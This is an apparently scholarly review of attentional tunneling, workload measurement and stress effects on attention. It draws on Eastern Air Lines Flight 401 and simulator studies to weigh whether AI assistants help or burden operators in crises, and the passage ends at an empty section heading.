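# Attention tunneling, working memory limits and AI assistants that add to operator workload in crises

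## Operators in a crisis and the argument about AI assistants

Pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators, clinicians and watch officers run systems in which a missed signal can kill people. They can attend to only a few things and hold only a few facts in mind at once, and an emergency strains both abilities. Software that detects faults, predicts what comes next or recommends an action could take over part of the load, but it also gives its users more to read, check and supervise. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, debated this trade-off well before modern AI, and some of their best-documented cases come from aviation.

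### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of December 29, 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner with 163 passengers and 13 crew on board approached Miami from New York. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light that confirms a locked nose wheel stayed dark. The captain raised and lowered the gear again, but the light still did not come on. At 11:34 p.m., eight minutes before the plane crashed, the crew told the tower that they would have to circle. The sequence that follows comes from the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States.

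The aircraft levelled off at 2,000 feet, and at 11:36:04 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer pulled the light assembly out of the panel and jammed it when he tried to put it back. At 11:37:08 the captain ordered the second officer into the electronics bay under the cockpit, where an optical sight shows whether the nose gear has locked. Sixteen seconds later the flight recorder registered a slight downward jolt. The NTSB thought the captain could conceivably have pushed against his control wheel while turning to speak to the second officer, which would have released the autopilot's altitude hold. The autopilot stayed on, but it now held the aircraft's pitch instead of its altitude. Eastern's procedures did not allow pilots to fly in this mode, so the crew had little experience of it.

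The aircraft sank 100 feet, and no one corrected it for half a minute. Then, 160 seconds before impact, the throttles began to move back. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots had eased them back on purpose, most probably while watching only the airspeed indicators. Because altitude hold was off, the reduced thrust caused the aircraft to descend.

At 11:40:38 a half-second chime signaled that the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude. On this type of aircraft an amber warning light accompanied the chime, but Eastern's configuration suppressed it below 2,500 feet. Nobody mentioned the chime or corrected the descent. The captain and first officer were in the middle of a two-minute discussion about how the landing gear light's lens assembly fitted into its socket. The second officer came up to report that he could see nothing, and an airline maintenance specialist left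 the jump seat to help him below, bringing the number of people working on the gear light problem to four.

A controller in Miami noticed a reading of 900 feet on his radar at 11:41:40 and asked the crew how things were coming along. They answered that they would like to turn back. His equipment sometimes displayed a wrong altitude for a few sweeps, so after hearing their answer he moved on to his other five flights. At 11:42:05 the first officer remarked that they had done something to the altitude. Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the Everglades. The crash killed 101 people, two of whom died later of their injuries.

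The only pre-impact fault investigators found in the aircraft was two burned-out bulbs. The crew was qualified and the weather was clear. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, because the landing-gear problem had distracted them. According to its analysis, the crew engaged the autopilot "to reduce workload", but the captain never made sure that one pilot was watching the flight path. The Board also warned that crews depend more on automatic systems as those systems become more reliable.

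### Operator, crisis, awareness, assistant

An operator is the person responsible for a system while it runs. A crisis is a period when the stakes are high, time is short, the diagnosis is uncertain and several tasks compete. Flight 401 only partly fits this definition. The aircraft had left New York with 85,000 pounds of fuel for a trip that should have burned 42,000, so the crew did not have to hurry. The case shows that trained people can lose sight of the most important number in the cockpit, but not that stress was the reason.

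Attention means selecting some information to process at the expense of the rest. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Operators can have information in front of them without attending to it or being aware of the situation it describes. For example, the altimeters, vertical speed indicators and pitch indicators in front of both pilots would all have shown the descent. Since perception comes first, an operator who misses a reading cannot understand it or use it to anticipate what comes next, and usually has no hint that anything is missing.

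An AI assistant is software that detects, predicts, recommends or acts on the operator's behalf while the operator stays responsible. Examples include a program that ranks security alerts and a language model that suggests where to send an ambulance. Older automation, such as a 1972 autopilot, was not AI, but it also acted for people who remained responsible for the result, so decades of research on it are relevant to AI assistants.

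### Measuring workload

Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, defined workload as the burden on a human operator of reaching a given level of performance. In their account, it depends on the circumstances and the operator's skills and perceptions as well as the task's requirements. They therefore distinguished imposed workload (the situation the operator meets) from experienced workload (the effect on the operator). An aviation briefing note, *Workload (OGHFA BN)*, expresses a similar idea as the ratio of the resources a task requires to those the person has available.

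Workload can be written as D / C, where D is the task's demand and C is the operator's capacity. An assistant that removes an amount s of demand but adds an amount a, through reading, checking and supervision, changes the workload to (D − s + a) / C. It reduces workload only if a is smaller than s. If stress also reduces C, any excess of a over s raises workload more than it would in calm conditions. The formula is only a way to keep track of these effects, because there are no agreed units for any of the four quantities.

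Researchers mostly measure workload with a questionnaire, the NASA-TLX. It asks people to rate six dimensions: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Before giving the ratings, each person compares the dimensions in all fifteen possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that matters more to their idea of workload. The number of times they pick a dimension, from zero to five, is its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. If someone always picks time pressure, that rating gets a third of the total weight. According to NASA's manual, these scores vary substantially less between raters than a single rating of overall workload does.

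Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the scale and found 29 that compared the unweighted version with the weighted one. The unweighted version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so she left the choice to readers.

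The scale has limits that matter especially in a crisis. Hart and Staveland point out that there is no objective standard for checking a workload rating, and that two similar scores can reflect quite different problems, such as time pressure in one task and stressful surroundings in another. People can directly report only their most recent experience, so a rating given after an emergency depends on what they remember of it. The scale also has no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high, and in 2006 Hart still thought one was a long way off.

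Workload ratings can also differ from performance. A person may do a hard task well but only with an unacceptable amount of effort. Monitoring a quiet display for a rare signal looks undemanding but can get very high workload ratings. *The dissociation of subjective measures of mental workload and performance*, a paper in NASA's archive, offers an explanation based on the theory that people have several separate pools of mental resources. On this account, performance depends on every stage of processing, from perception to hand movement, while felt workload depends on total effort and especially on the demands on perception and thought. Two tasks that compete for the same hand could interfere badly with each other, so performance would suffer even though the tasks didn't feel especially taxing.

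Physiological signs of workload add to the disagreement, since heart rate rises with fear and exertion as well as with mental effort. In *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) cite work showing that combinations of body-worn sensors and eye trackers can estimate load with better than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but they consider such equipment too fragile and intrusive for a submarine's watch floor. Workload measures often diverge, and Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) devote an article to the problem, *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* In *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room with Plant Technology*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues recommend that nuclear control rooms combine several measures of workload with measures of situation awareness, teamwork and trust.

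Situation awareness does not resolve the question either. Hart calls it as ill-defined and as useful as workload, and the studies in her survey found positive, negative and null correlations between the two. An assistant might lower the workload operators feel while their decisions get worse, or improve their decisions while demanding more effort. A study that reports only workload or only decision quality does not establish the effect on the other.

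### The argument that assistants make a crisis worse

The argument has four premises:

1. In a crisis, attention fixes on too few things.
2. Working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for seconds at a time, has little room, and stress may reduce it further.
3. An operator has to read, check and supervise an assistant with the same attention and the same memory.
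4. At peak demand, this work costs more than the assistant saves.

The conclusion is that such an assistant worsens performance in a crisis.

Human-factors researchers use "attentional tunneling" to mean staying with one display, task or explanation for too long, given the consequences of neglecting the others. Flight 401 is a likely example. The premise about memory rests on laboratory estimates of around four items. Its claim about stress needs the hedge because the effect of acute stress seems to depend on how people judge their situation. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in emergency medical services, cites evidence of this in clinicians. Those who think they have sufficient resources may gain in attention and motor performance, while those who think their resources are insufficient tend to do worse in working memory, recall and overall organization of the task.

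The least controversial of the four claims is that an assistant creates work for the operator. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the strain of continually monitoring, interpreting and validating an AI system's output "verification fatigue". Explanations should make checking easier, but they can also overload working memory and push people towards shortcuts such as accepting the answer unexamined. Checking also takes time, which is short in a crisis. Studies cited in *From 911 to Hospital* found that people follow an AI's advice less blindly when they have enough time to decide after receiving it.

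The argument therefore depends on whether the assistant adds more work than it saves when demand peaks. The three other premises could all be true of an assistant that saves far more work than it adds. Researchers use the term "clumsy automation" for automation that saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is much, but having a term for it does not show how common it is.

Conklin and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. They describe a submarine technician who helps run the combat systems and, in the concept they develop, also monitors cyber defence for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. AI software flags anomalies and attaches step-by-step justifications for the technician to review. Many alerts are misconfigurations that the crew cannot fix at sea, and they appear in the same list as real intrusions. The technician's load peaks at times such as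 a shallow transit through crowded water, when an intrusion would also do the most damage. A system that sends notifications based only on its own confidence would send as many then as on a quiet passage. Conklin and colleagues expect the technician either to ignore the display or to approve whatever it recommends.

This argument is persuasive, but Conklin and colleagues say that its core claim, that data about the vessel's surroundings can predict when human review gets worse, is still a hypothesis. Their remedy also uses more AI, namely software that estimates the technician's load and holds back low-value alerts when that load is high.

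The argument also draws a conclusion about performance from premises about demands on attention and memory. Workload and performance often don't change together, so an operator could finish a crisis more tired and yet have handled it better. The argument therefore needs evidence about outcomes as well as effort.

### The case for bringing assistance in

Defenders of AI assistants can accept that attention is narrow and working memory small, because they see these limits as the reason to build assistants. A person under stress forgets readings, stops scanning and overlooks changes. Software can filter large amounts of data, store what the operator would forget and detect what nobody is looking at. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* that armed forces give much the same reason for their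 interest, although the assistant tested in the study distracted its users.

Some crisis workers report feeling less stress with an AI assistant. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) concerns counsellors who use an AI copilot while handling several chats at once, some of them about suicide. In its survey, 78.6% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less stress when they used the copilot. In interviews, 85% named cognitive overload as a cue for turning to it, the opposite of what one would expect if assistants added to workload. These are the counsellors' own impressions, and they don't show whether the people in distress received better help.

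Disaster managers face a similar problem when sensor networks, crowdsourced reports and predictive models all send information to one control room. *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* (2025) recommends filters that display only the readings beyond a set threshold, but notes that people must still check the alerts and choose the response. *Gaze-Aware Support for Security Surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) addresses tunneling directly with Scantracker, a tool that follows the gaze of security staff watching banks of cameras and alerts them to cameras they have neglected. These alerts still interrupt the staff, but they respond to a lapse in attention that has already occurred.

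Flight 401 gives the defenders some support. The crew missed a half-second chime, and the NTSB responded by asking for more machine warnings. It wanted the amber altitude light to flash below 2,500 feet as well, and it urged the Federal Aviation Administration to speed up its rules on ground proximity warning devices. Such a device gives the crew nothing to read or supervise on an ordinary flight. It demands their attention only when the ground is close and nothing else deserves that attention more.

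## Attentional tunneling: what it is and what causes it

The crew of Flight 401 concentrated on a landing-gear light while the aircraft lost height. Most difficult work requires concentration. It becomes attentional tunneling, under the definition that aviation researchers usually quote, when a person attends to one channel of information, one diagnostic hypothesis or one task goal for a time "that is longer than optimal" (Wickens, 2005, *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*). The optimal time depends on the expected harm from neglecting events on other channels, other hypotheses and other tasks.

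### When concentration becomes tunneling

An expected cost is an event's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each minute without checking the altimeter carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash that would kill 100 people. Each minute of neglect then adds 0.1 expected deaths, which far outweighs the benefit of freeing a jammed bulb a minute sooner.

*Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, describes a model by Freed (2000) that breaks the decision to switch tasks into four factors. One is urgency, the time left before it is too late to start. For example, a four-minute task due in five minutes must be started within one minute. The other three are the consequences of not doing the task, how long it takes, and what is lost by switching, which can be reason enough to finish the current task first. Operators ought to consider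 these factors, but according to the chapter, nobody had fully tested whether they do.

A surgeon works on a bleeding artery for ten minutes without once looking at the patient's monitor. If the patient would die without her full attention and an anaesthetist is watching the monitor, she is not tunneling, because ignoring the monitor adds little risk and looking away could kill the patient. But if the bleeding slows to an ooze, the anaesthetist calls out that the patient's oxygen is falling, and she carries on as before, she is tunneling. Someone who only timed her gaze would record the same behaviour in both cases.

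A pilot may also tunnel while looking at the right gauge. If he stares at a falling oil-pressure reading but remains convinced that the sensor is broken, his attention has stayed too long on a hypothesis. Wickens's definition covers this case, but eye tracking would not detect it.

The definition does not specify whose expectations count. The crew of Flight 401 had engaged the autopilot and presumably believed that it was holding their altitude, so by their own estimate ignoring the altimeters carried little risk. A careful pilot would have considered that autopilots sometimes change mode and that checking an altimeter takes only a second. If tunneling is to include mistakes like theirs, the definition has to be based on what a competent operator would have expected in their place. That expectation must use only the information available at the time, or every accident would count as tunneling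 in hindsight.

Experimenters find this standard hard to apply and sometimes do without it. Begault, Christopher and colleagues (2016), in *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling*, had sixteen people memorize sequences of numbers or colours while listening for an aircraft call sign in a stream of spoken digits. They gave feedback only on the memory task, to bias people towards it, and defined tunneling as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected. Such a drop shows that participants neglected the call signs, but it doesn't show that this was a mistake, because they may simply have worked out which task counted.

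### Related failures

Tunneling refers to how a person distributes attention, whereas several related terms refer to a missed event. One of these is inattentional blindness, which Kennedy (2021) defines as failing to notice a clearly visible but unexpected event while attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, people are asked to count passes in a video of a basketball game and fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. These viewers are inattentionally blind, but they have not tunneled, because their task gives them no reason to look for anything else and they lose nothing by missing the gorilla. A pilot who stares at a map for too long on a night when nothing goes wrong has tunneled without missing anything.

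People can miss sounds in the same way, which is called inattentional deafness. Begault and colleagues cite experiments in which a demanding visual search made people miss a sound even when they fully expected it. This may be why nobody on Flight 401 reacted to the altitude chime, though the crew may also have heard it and dismissed it.

Change blindness means failing to notice that something has changed. It can affect people who distribute their attention sensibly, because a digit that changes while they are looking elsewhere may seem unremarkable when they look back. Target fixation is a pilots' term for concentrating on a target until one flies into it or into the ground, and is best seen as a special case of tunneling. Attentional narrowing is a proposed effect of stress in which people use a smaller range of cues. It is one possible cause of tunneling, but people can also tunnel while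 calm.

Confirmation bias is the hardest to separate from tunneling on a hypothesis. It affects how people seek and weigh evidence, whereas tunneling affects how long they stay with one idea. A doctor can consider three diagnoses for a reasonable time and still give too much weight to the test that favours her first guess. Another may weigh all the results fairly but never ask what else could explain them. The two failures probably reinforce each other, since evidence that seems to support a diagnosis is a reason to stay with it.

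### A model of where people look

To say that someone looked at one thing for too long, researchers need an account of where people normally look and why. The SEEV model provides one. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe it in words. Salience guides the eyes to a location, and the effort of moving attention there holds them back. People also look where they expect to see something happen and where missing an event would be costly. The four contributions add up, and each can have its own weight. As an equation, this comes to:

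attention to an area = (s × salience) − (f × effort) + (x × expectancy) + (v × value)

The letters s, f, x and v are the weights. Value is the priority of the task that the area serves multiplied by the relevance of the event to that task. Effort grows with the distance between displays. Salience depends mostly on how strongly an area contrasts with its background, and expectancy on how often the information there changes.

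Suppose a pilot has a bright moving map straight ahead and an altimeter off to one side. The numbers below are invented, and all four weights are 1.

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value (priority × relevance) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Altimeter | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 1.0 |

The map gets more attention. If the pilot considered only expectancy and value, the altimeter would score higher, 1.1 to 0.8. *Executive Control* calls salience and effort "nuisance properties" because they influence where people look without regard to what matters. A well-trained operator relies on expectancy and value. The gap between where people look and where they would look based on those two alone is therefore a rough measure of tunneling, at least of the kind that shows in eye movements.

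SEEV predicts gaze well in ordinary flight. Wickens and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how long pilots looked at different areas in three studies of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. They extended the model to predict missed events. In this version, a simulated eye scans the cockpit twice a second, and an unexpected event counts as missed if the eye has not landed on it within 7.5 seconds of its appearance. They chose this limit because it best fitted earlier data, and they admit that it has no other firm basis.

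### Head-up displays

A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent surface in front of the pilot, who can read it without looking down or refocusing. In the SEEV model, this removes almost all the effort of shifting attention between the instruments and the outside world. One would expect pilots who use the display to notice more of what happens outside.

*Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980) reported the first well-known test of this idea. Eight airline pilots flew approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator, 18 with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments, in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. When an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two pilots never saw the obstacle while using the display. However,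 pilots kept to the flight path better with the display in every condition. The study had only eight pilots and did not test the detection result for statistical significance, so it suggests that head-up displays can delay detection but does not reliably measure the delay.

Later work supports both parts of this claim. Wickens and colleagues cite a 2000 meta-analysis by Fadden, Wickens and Ververs, which found that head-up displays helped with most tasks but made pilots worse at detecting very rare events. In their own meta-analysis, Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 simulator studies of unexpected events, such as engine failures and aircraft straying onto the runway. Pilots missed 36% of events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one. They missed 46% of events inside the cockpit with the display and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

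One result in the pooled data also fits badly with the usual account. Wickens and colleagues separated complete surprises, the first odd event a pilot met in an experiment, from later events that were merely unexpected. Pilots missed more of the later events with a head-up display than without one (40% against 28%). They missed fewer of the complete surprises with the display (37% against 48%), although this difference was not significant. Wickens and colleagues suspect that the comparison was unfair, because some of the studies without a head-up display used another display that drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit.

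A pilot using a head-up display can look straight at an obstacle while their attention stays on the symbols in front of it. A model of gaze cannot easily represent this, and Wickens and colleagues did not include the head-up display effect among the three they tried to predict with their model.

Helmet displays move with the pilot's head, which adds the task of aiming. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) had 18 military pilots keep a simulated aircraft level in cloud while turning their heads to hold a moving cross inside a circle. Pilots pushed the stick the wrong way an average of 2.8 times without aiming, 3.9 times with a large circle and 4.9 times with a small one. Aiming with the large circle was so easy that pilots almost never lost the cross, but it still made their flying less accurate. Filling the display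 with about 54 irrelevant marks made no difference.

Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that aiming caused tunneling. It may have, but almost any second task takes some attention from the first, and the researchers told the pilots to treat both tasks as equally important. The experiment does not show that the pilots gave aiming more attention than those instructions justified.

### Three-dimensional displays

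Wickens and colleagues suspected that the highway in the sky, also called a tunnel display, had distorted their comparison. It draws the planned route as a row of boxes over a computer-generated picture of the terrain, and the pilot steers through the boxes. In 2009, Wickens and Alexander discussed a series of simulator studies at two NASA centres and the University of Illinois that tested whether pilots using advanced displays noticed hazards on or near their flight path. The pilots missed hazards often enough to cause concern, and they missed more when a compelling three-dimensional display attracted their attention.

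In the meta-analysis, pilots missed 55% of completely surprising events outside the window when they flew with a highway display and 33% when they flew without it. *Executive Control* instead describes the research as showing that pilots with conventional instruments did not miss such events. The pooled figures are more believable because they come from more studies. They suggest that pilots often miss these events without the display and miss them more often with it.

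*Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (Iani and Wickens, 2007) presents the most careful challenge to the tunneling account. Forty pilots, averaging 430 flying hours, each flew three eight-minute curved approaches in a simulator. Half used a highway display, and half a baseline display that gave the same guidance as written headings and altitudes. Four minutes into the third approach, a storm on the navigation map changed direction. About 45 seconds later, the pilots had to choose between a short path, which the storm might threaten, and a longer one. The storm was dangerous for some pilots and harmless for others, and some also heard a weather warning from air traffic control.

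Of the people who flew with the highway display, 60% said afterwards that they had noticed the change in the storm, compared with 20% of the others. If the display had caused tunneling, its users should have noticed the change less often. A spoken warning raised the figure from 40% to 80% with the highway display and from zero to 40% without it. The highway group also flew more accurately, straying 15 metres from the path on average, against 203 metres for the others. When the storm was dangerous, the highway group's flying got worse in the ten seconds after it turned. Iani and Wickens took this to mean that the group had shifted its attention to the weather.

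They explain this by saying that a compelling display has two opposite effects. It can hold pilots' attention, but it also makes flying easier, which can free effort for watching other things. They think the second effect was stronger in their experiment because watching the weather was part of the pilots' job and the map was inside the cockpit, whereas the studies that found tunneling used true surprises outside the window. This is plausible, but each combination of conditions had only five pilots, and the measure of noticing relied on what they remembered after landing.

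The highway display also raises the question in Wickens's definition. To reproduce its effect, Wickens and colleagues raised the main flight display's value from 0.3 to 1.0 and its rate of change from 0.4 to 1.0, the maximum for both. With these settings, the model predicted the extra missed events fairly well. But if the display does carry more important and faster-changing information, pilots are partly right to look at it more. The higher miss rate shows that doing so has a drawback, but one still has to show that the drawback outweighs the benefit.

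### Faults and trusted automation

Wickens lists four causes of attentional tunneling: the location of head-up displays, compelling 3D displays, fault management (as on Flight 401) and automation-induced complacency. The first two are features of equipment. A person who stops partway through diagnosing a fault has to reconstruct their reasoning later. *Executive Control* describes troubleshooting, during which people miss other important events, as one of the main sources of tunneling.

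Automation can create the problem that captures an operator's attention. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, describe flight-simulator experiments in which operators came into conflict with an automated mission-management system. The operators focused almost entirely on resolving the conflict and neglected visual and auditory alarms. Dehais and colleagues point out that this is a problem for designers, who would normally use an alarm to break an operator's concentration.

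A model by Wickens and colleagues predicted that pilots monitoring a display of nearby traffic would miss 52% of completely unexpected events outside the window, and 83% when an engine also failed. However, the researchers represented the engine failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's field of view. The model therefore shows how much narrowed attention could matter, but it is not evidence that a fault narrows attention.

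Complacency makes operators underestimate the risk of neglect. An operator who trusts an automatic system more than its reliability warrants expects little harm from ignoring it, so something else can hold the operator's attention indefinitely. Both causes were probably present on Flight 401, where the crew was trying to solve the problem with the light and the autopilot gave them reason to think this was safe. The two causes are also hard to separate in experiments. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues found that advanced cockpit displays made pilots worse at detecting abnormal events, and they attribute this to both tunneling and complacency.

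### From the simulator to the accident

Wickens's 2005 paper also discusses the difficulty of generalizing from laboratory findings to real mishaps. Surprise is part of the difficulty because, as Begault and colleagues note, an experimenter can usually surprise a crew with an engine failure only once per block of trials, so each pilot yields very little data. Wickens and colleagues had to pool studies that differed in many ways, and they accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance, twice the usual limit.

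The researchers had also planned to include accident reports from the NTSB. In the most relevant reports, pilots had eventually detected the problem in nearly every case. The miss rate, the main measure in the simulator studies, was therefore no use for accidents, where the question is usually whether the crew noticed in time. Flight recorders rarely show when a pilot first noticed something, because they do not track eye movements.

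On average, pilots in the simulator studies missed 32% of unexpected events. That figure cannot be taken as the share of real emergencies that pilots notice too late, because experimenters arrange for something to go wrong, whereas a pilot may fly for years without meeting a truck on the runway. Real airliners also have a second pilot, and the predictions of 52% and 83% assumed only one. Accident records overstate the danger of concentration, because investigators study the flights on which it ended in a crash, and nobody counts the flights on which the same concentration helped pilots fix the fault.

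Wickens and colleagues claim only "a modest degree of representativeness" for the simulator studies, because pilots in real accidents have missed such events too. That seems about right. The experiments show that capable pilots miss conspicuous things and that some displays make this more likely, but not how often tunneling causes accidents.

### What makes a display compelling

Iani and Wickens warn that "compelling" can become a circular explanation. People call a task compelling because it resists interruption, then say it resists interruption because it is compelling. Researchers can avoid this by naming the features that should make a display compelling before testing whether people neglect other things while using it.

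Realism is the cause usually suggested, because a picture of the terrain can seem like the terrain itself. Location also matters. In an earlier report on the same experiment, Iani and Wickens (2004) mention "keyholing", Woods's 1984 term for losing track of the edges of a display because its centre holds attention. They also distinguish complex tasks, which leave little attention for anything else, from compelling tasks, which can hold attention even when they are only moderately difficult.

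Interest matters too, even when there is no picture. *Executive Control* cites a meta-analysis of mobile phone use and driving, in which real conversations disrupted driving more than laboratory tasks that imitated the mental work of conversation. The conversations were about current events or personal stories, while the laboratory tasks had no interesting content. Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues therefore include interest, along with priority, difficulty and salience, in a model of how people switch between tasks.

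A stream of fluent text from an AI assistant could also be compelling, but this is an inference that none of these experiments tested. The text would concern the problem the operator is trying to solve, so it would combine interest with fault management. New words appearing on a screen are salient, and they give the reader a reason to expect more. People also prefer to switch tasks at a natural stopping point, such as the end of a paragraph, and an assistant that keeps writing delays that point. A well-written explanation might also keep an operator on one hypothesis, a form of tunneling that does not depend on where the operator looks.

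There are reasons to doubt the inference. Text has none of the realism of a three-dimensional display. *Executive Control* reports that people manage their tasks better when they read complex information than when they hear it, because text is still there when they come back. A clear summary might also make the main task easy enough to leave operators attention for other things, as the highway display left Iani and Wickens's pilots attention for a storm on the map. Eye tracking could show how long operators read an assistant's text and what they miss meanwhile, but researchers would still need to know how useful the reading was to them.

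## Whether stress itself narrows attention

After more than sixty years of research, psychologists still disagree about whether fear narrows attention. Many people assume that it does, and that a crisis therefore makes tunneling worse, though people can also tunnel while calm. If they are right, operators in a crisis take in less from every screen, including the AI assistant's, just when there is most to take in.

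### Easterbrook's hypothesis

In the classic statement of the idea, *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (1959), Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal, a state of heightened activation, consistently reduces the range of cues a person uses, and that peripheral cues go first. A cue is a piece of information that someone can act on, such as a gauge reading or a colleague's remark. Easterbrook called a cue peripheral if it was only occasionally or partially relevant to the task, regardless of its location, so even a light in the middle of a panel can be peripheral.

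The same narrowing of attention can help with one task and harm another. Suppose a calm plant operator tracks eight readings and stress cuts this to three, with the least relevant going first. Closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit requires only two readings, the pressure and the valve's position. Stress removes five of the six readings that could distract, so the operator should respond faster. Working out why the pressure is falling may require five readings: pressure, temperature, tank level, pump speed and room humidity. With only three of them, a leak and a faulty sensor can look the same.

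More generally, if a task needs k cues and a person uses n, the person uses n − k distracting cues when n is larger and misses k − n needed cues when n is smaller. As arousal lowers n, performance should improve until n equals k and then get worse. The decline starts earlier in tasks that need many cues. This would explain the Yerkes–Dodson law, the old generalization that people perform best at moderate arousal. It also offers a way to define task difficulty, which *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* points out is otherwise subjective.

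Easterbrook reinterpreted earlier experiments on animal learning, on tasks that combine perception and movement, and on incidental learning, rather than running a new one. His hypothesis is also easy to fit to results after the fact, because researchers can call the cues people stopped using under stress irrelevant if performance was good and relevant if it was bad. Researchers can test it only if they rank the cues by relevance before the experiment starts.

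### Arousal-biased competition

Mather and Sutherland (2011), in *Arousal-biased competition in perception and memory*, proposed instead that arousal strengthens whatever is already winning the competition for a person's limited attention and weakens the rest. Something can win because it stands out or because it matters to what the person is trying to do. On this account, arousal does not always favor central cues over peripheral ones.

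In the earlier example of a pilot with a bright map and an altimeter, the map scored 1.2 and the altimeter 1.0. If attention is proportional to the scores, the map gets 55% of it. Suppose that arousal exaggerates differences by raising each score to the fourth power, an arbitrary choice made for illustration. The map's share then rises to 67%. A well-trained pilot who ignored salience and effort would score the altimeter at 1.1 and the map at 0.8, and the same arousal would raise the altimeter's share from 58% to 78%. Stress could therefore make the first pilot neglect the altimeter and the well-trained one watch it more closely.

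The theories also differ on whether stress makes an operator more likely to ignore a large flashing message about a routine matter during an emergency. On Easterbrook's account it should, because the message is irrelevant to the task. On Mather and Sutherland's account, the effect depends on what has priority at that moment. Under stress, an operator with a firm plan may ignore the message even more completely, while one who is unsure what to do may be drawn to it because it is the most conspicuous thing on the screen. If Easterbrook is right, a moderately stressed operator should still notice a faint but important message as long as it is central to the task, whereas Mather and Sutherland's account implies that stress could make an operator who isn't looking for it even less likely to notice it.

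Some experiments support the idea of competition. In *Evidence for Arousal-Biased Competition in Perceptual Learning*, participants searched for a line tilted at 55 degrees. This line stood out when the other lines were at 80 degrees and blended in when they were at 50. Arousal helped people learn the tilt of the conspicuous line more precisely. Zsidó summarizes the work on tilted lines in *The effect of emotional arousal on visual attentional performance* (2023) and adds that arousing pictures made people worse at identifying the line when it was inconspicuous. He also describes a 2018 experiment by Sutherland and Mather, in which 55 people heard sounds before looking for letters. Arousing sounds helped them identify the letters that stood out but not the others.

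The claim that arousal impairs the processing of lower-priority information has weaker support. In *Encoding of goal-relevant stimuli is strengthened by emotional arousal in memory*, arousal improved people's memory for the objects they had been told to attend to but did not worsen their memory for competing objects. Zsidó also reports five experiments by Ásgeirsson and Nieuwenhuis in which arousing pictures and sounds had no effect on visual search, although the pictures changed the participants' brain activity. None of the five had more than 41 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect.

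### Desserts, rocks and the width of attention

Much of the modern research on narrowing has used pictures of food. In 2008, Gable and Harmon-Jones showed 32 psychology students pictures of desserts and rocks. After each picture, the students had to find a letter in a figure such as a large H made of small Fs. The faster people find the small letters compared with the large ones, the narrower their attention. The students' attention was narrower after desserts than after rocks, and Gable and Harmon-Jones attributed this to the strength of the urge to approach the desserts.

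*A registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)* (Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with new pictures. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the design before the researchers collected any data. They recruited 232 people aged 18 to 40 living in the United States through an online platform, and analysed data from 204 after excluding 28 for low accuracy. Each person saw 32 pictures twice, for six seconds at a time, and searched for a T or an H after each one. Half the participants saw pictures of a single object and half saw pictures of many scattered objects, because a single object, such as a cake, might narrow attention even in someone who does not want it.

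Participants found large letters faster than small ones, as is usual in this task, so the experiment could detect a known effect. But it made no difference whether they had just seen a dessert or a rock, or one object or many. In an exploratory analysis, the data favoured no effect of desserts by about 12 to 1. Participants' ratings of how pleasant each picture was, and how strongly it made them want to approach or avoid it, did not predict the breadth of their attention either.

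Other researchers have obtained different results. Goodhew and colleagues cite a 2016 replication by Domachowska and colleagues that found narrowing with both the original pictures and a set comparing food with animals and flowers. They also cite a 2014 study by Liu and colleagues in which strong motivation narrowed attention whether the pictures were pleasant or unpleasant. Goodhew and colleagues suggest that the original effect may have come from visual features of the pictures rather than from emotion, but this does not easily explain why a second set of food pictures also produced it. They list three other studies in which emotion or motivation had no reliable effect on the breadth of attention.

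The 2025 experiment is good evidence that mildly motivating pictures do not reliably narrow attention. It is a less direct test of Easterbrook's hypothesis, because the letter task measures how large an area people attend to, while his hypothesis is about how many cues they use and how relevant those cues are. For example, an operator who attends only to one small screen could still use every cue on it.

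### What arousal does to a task

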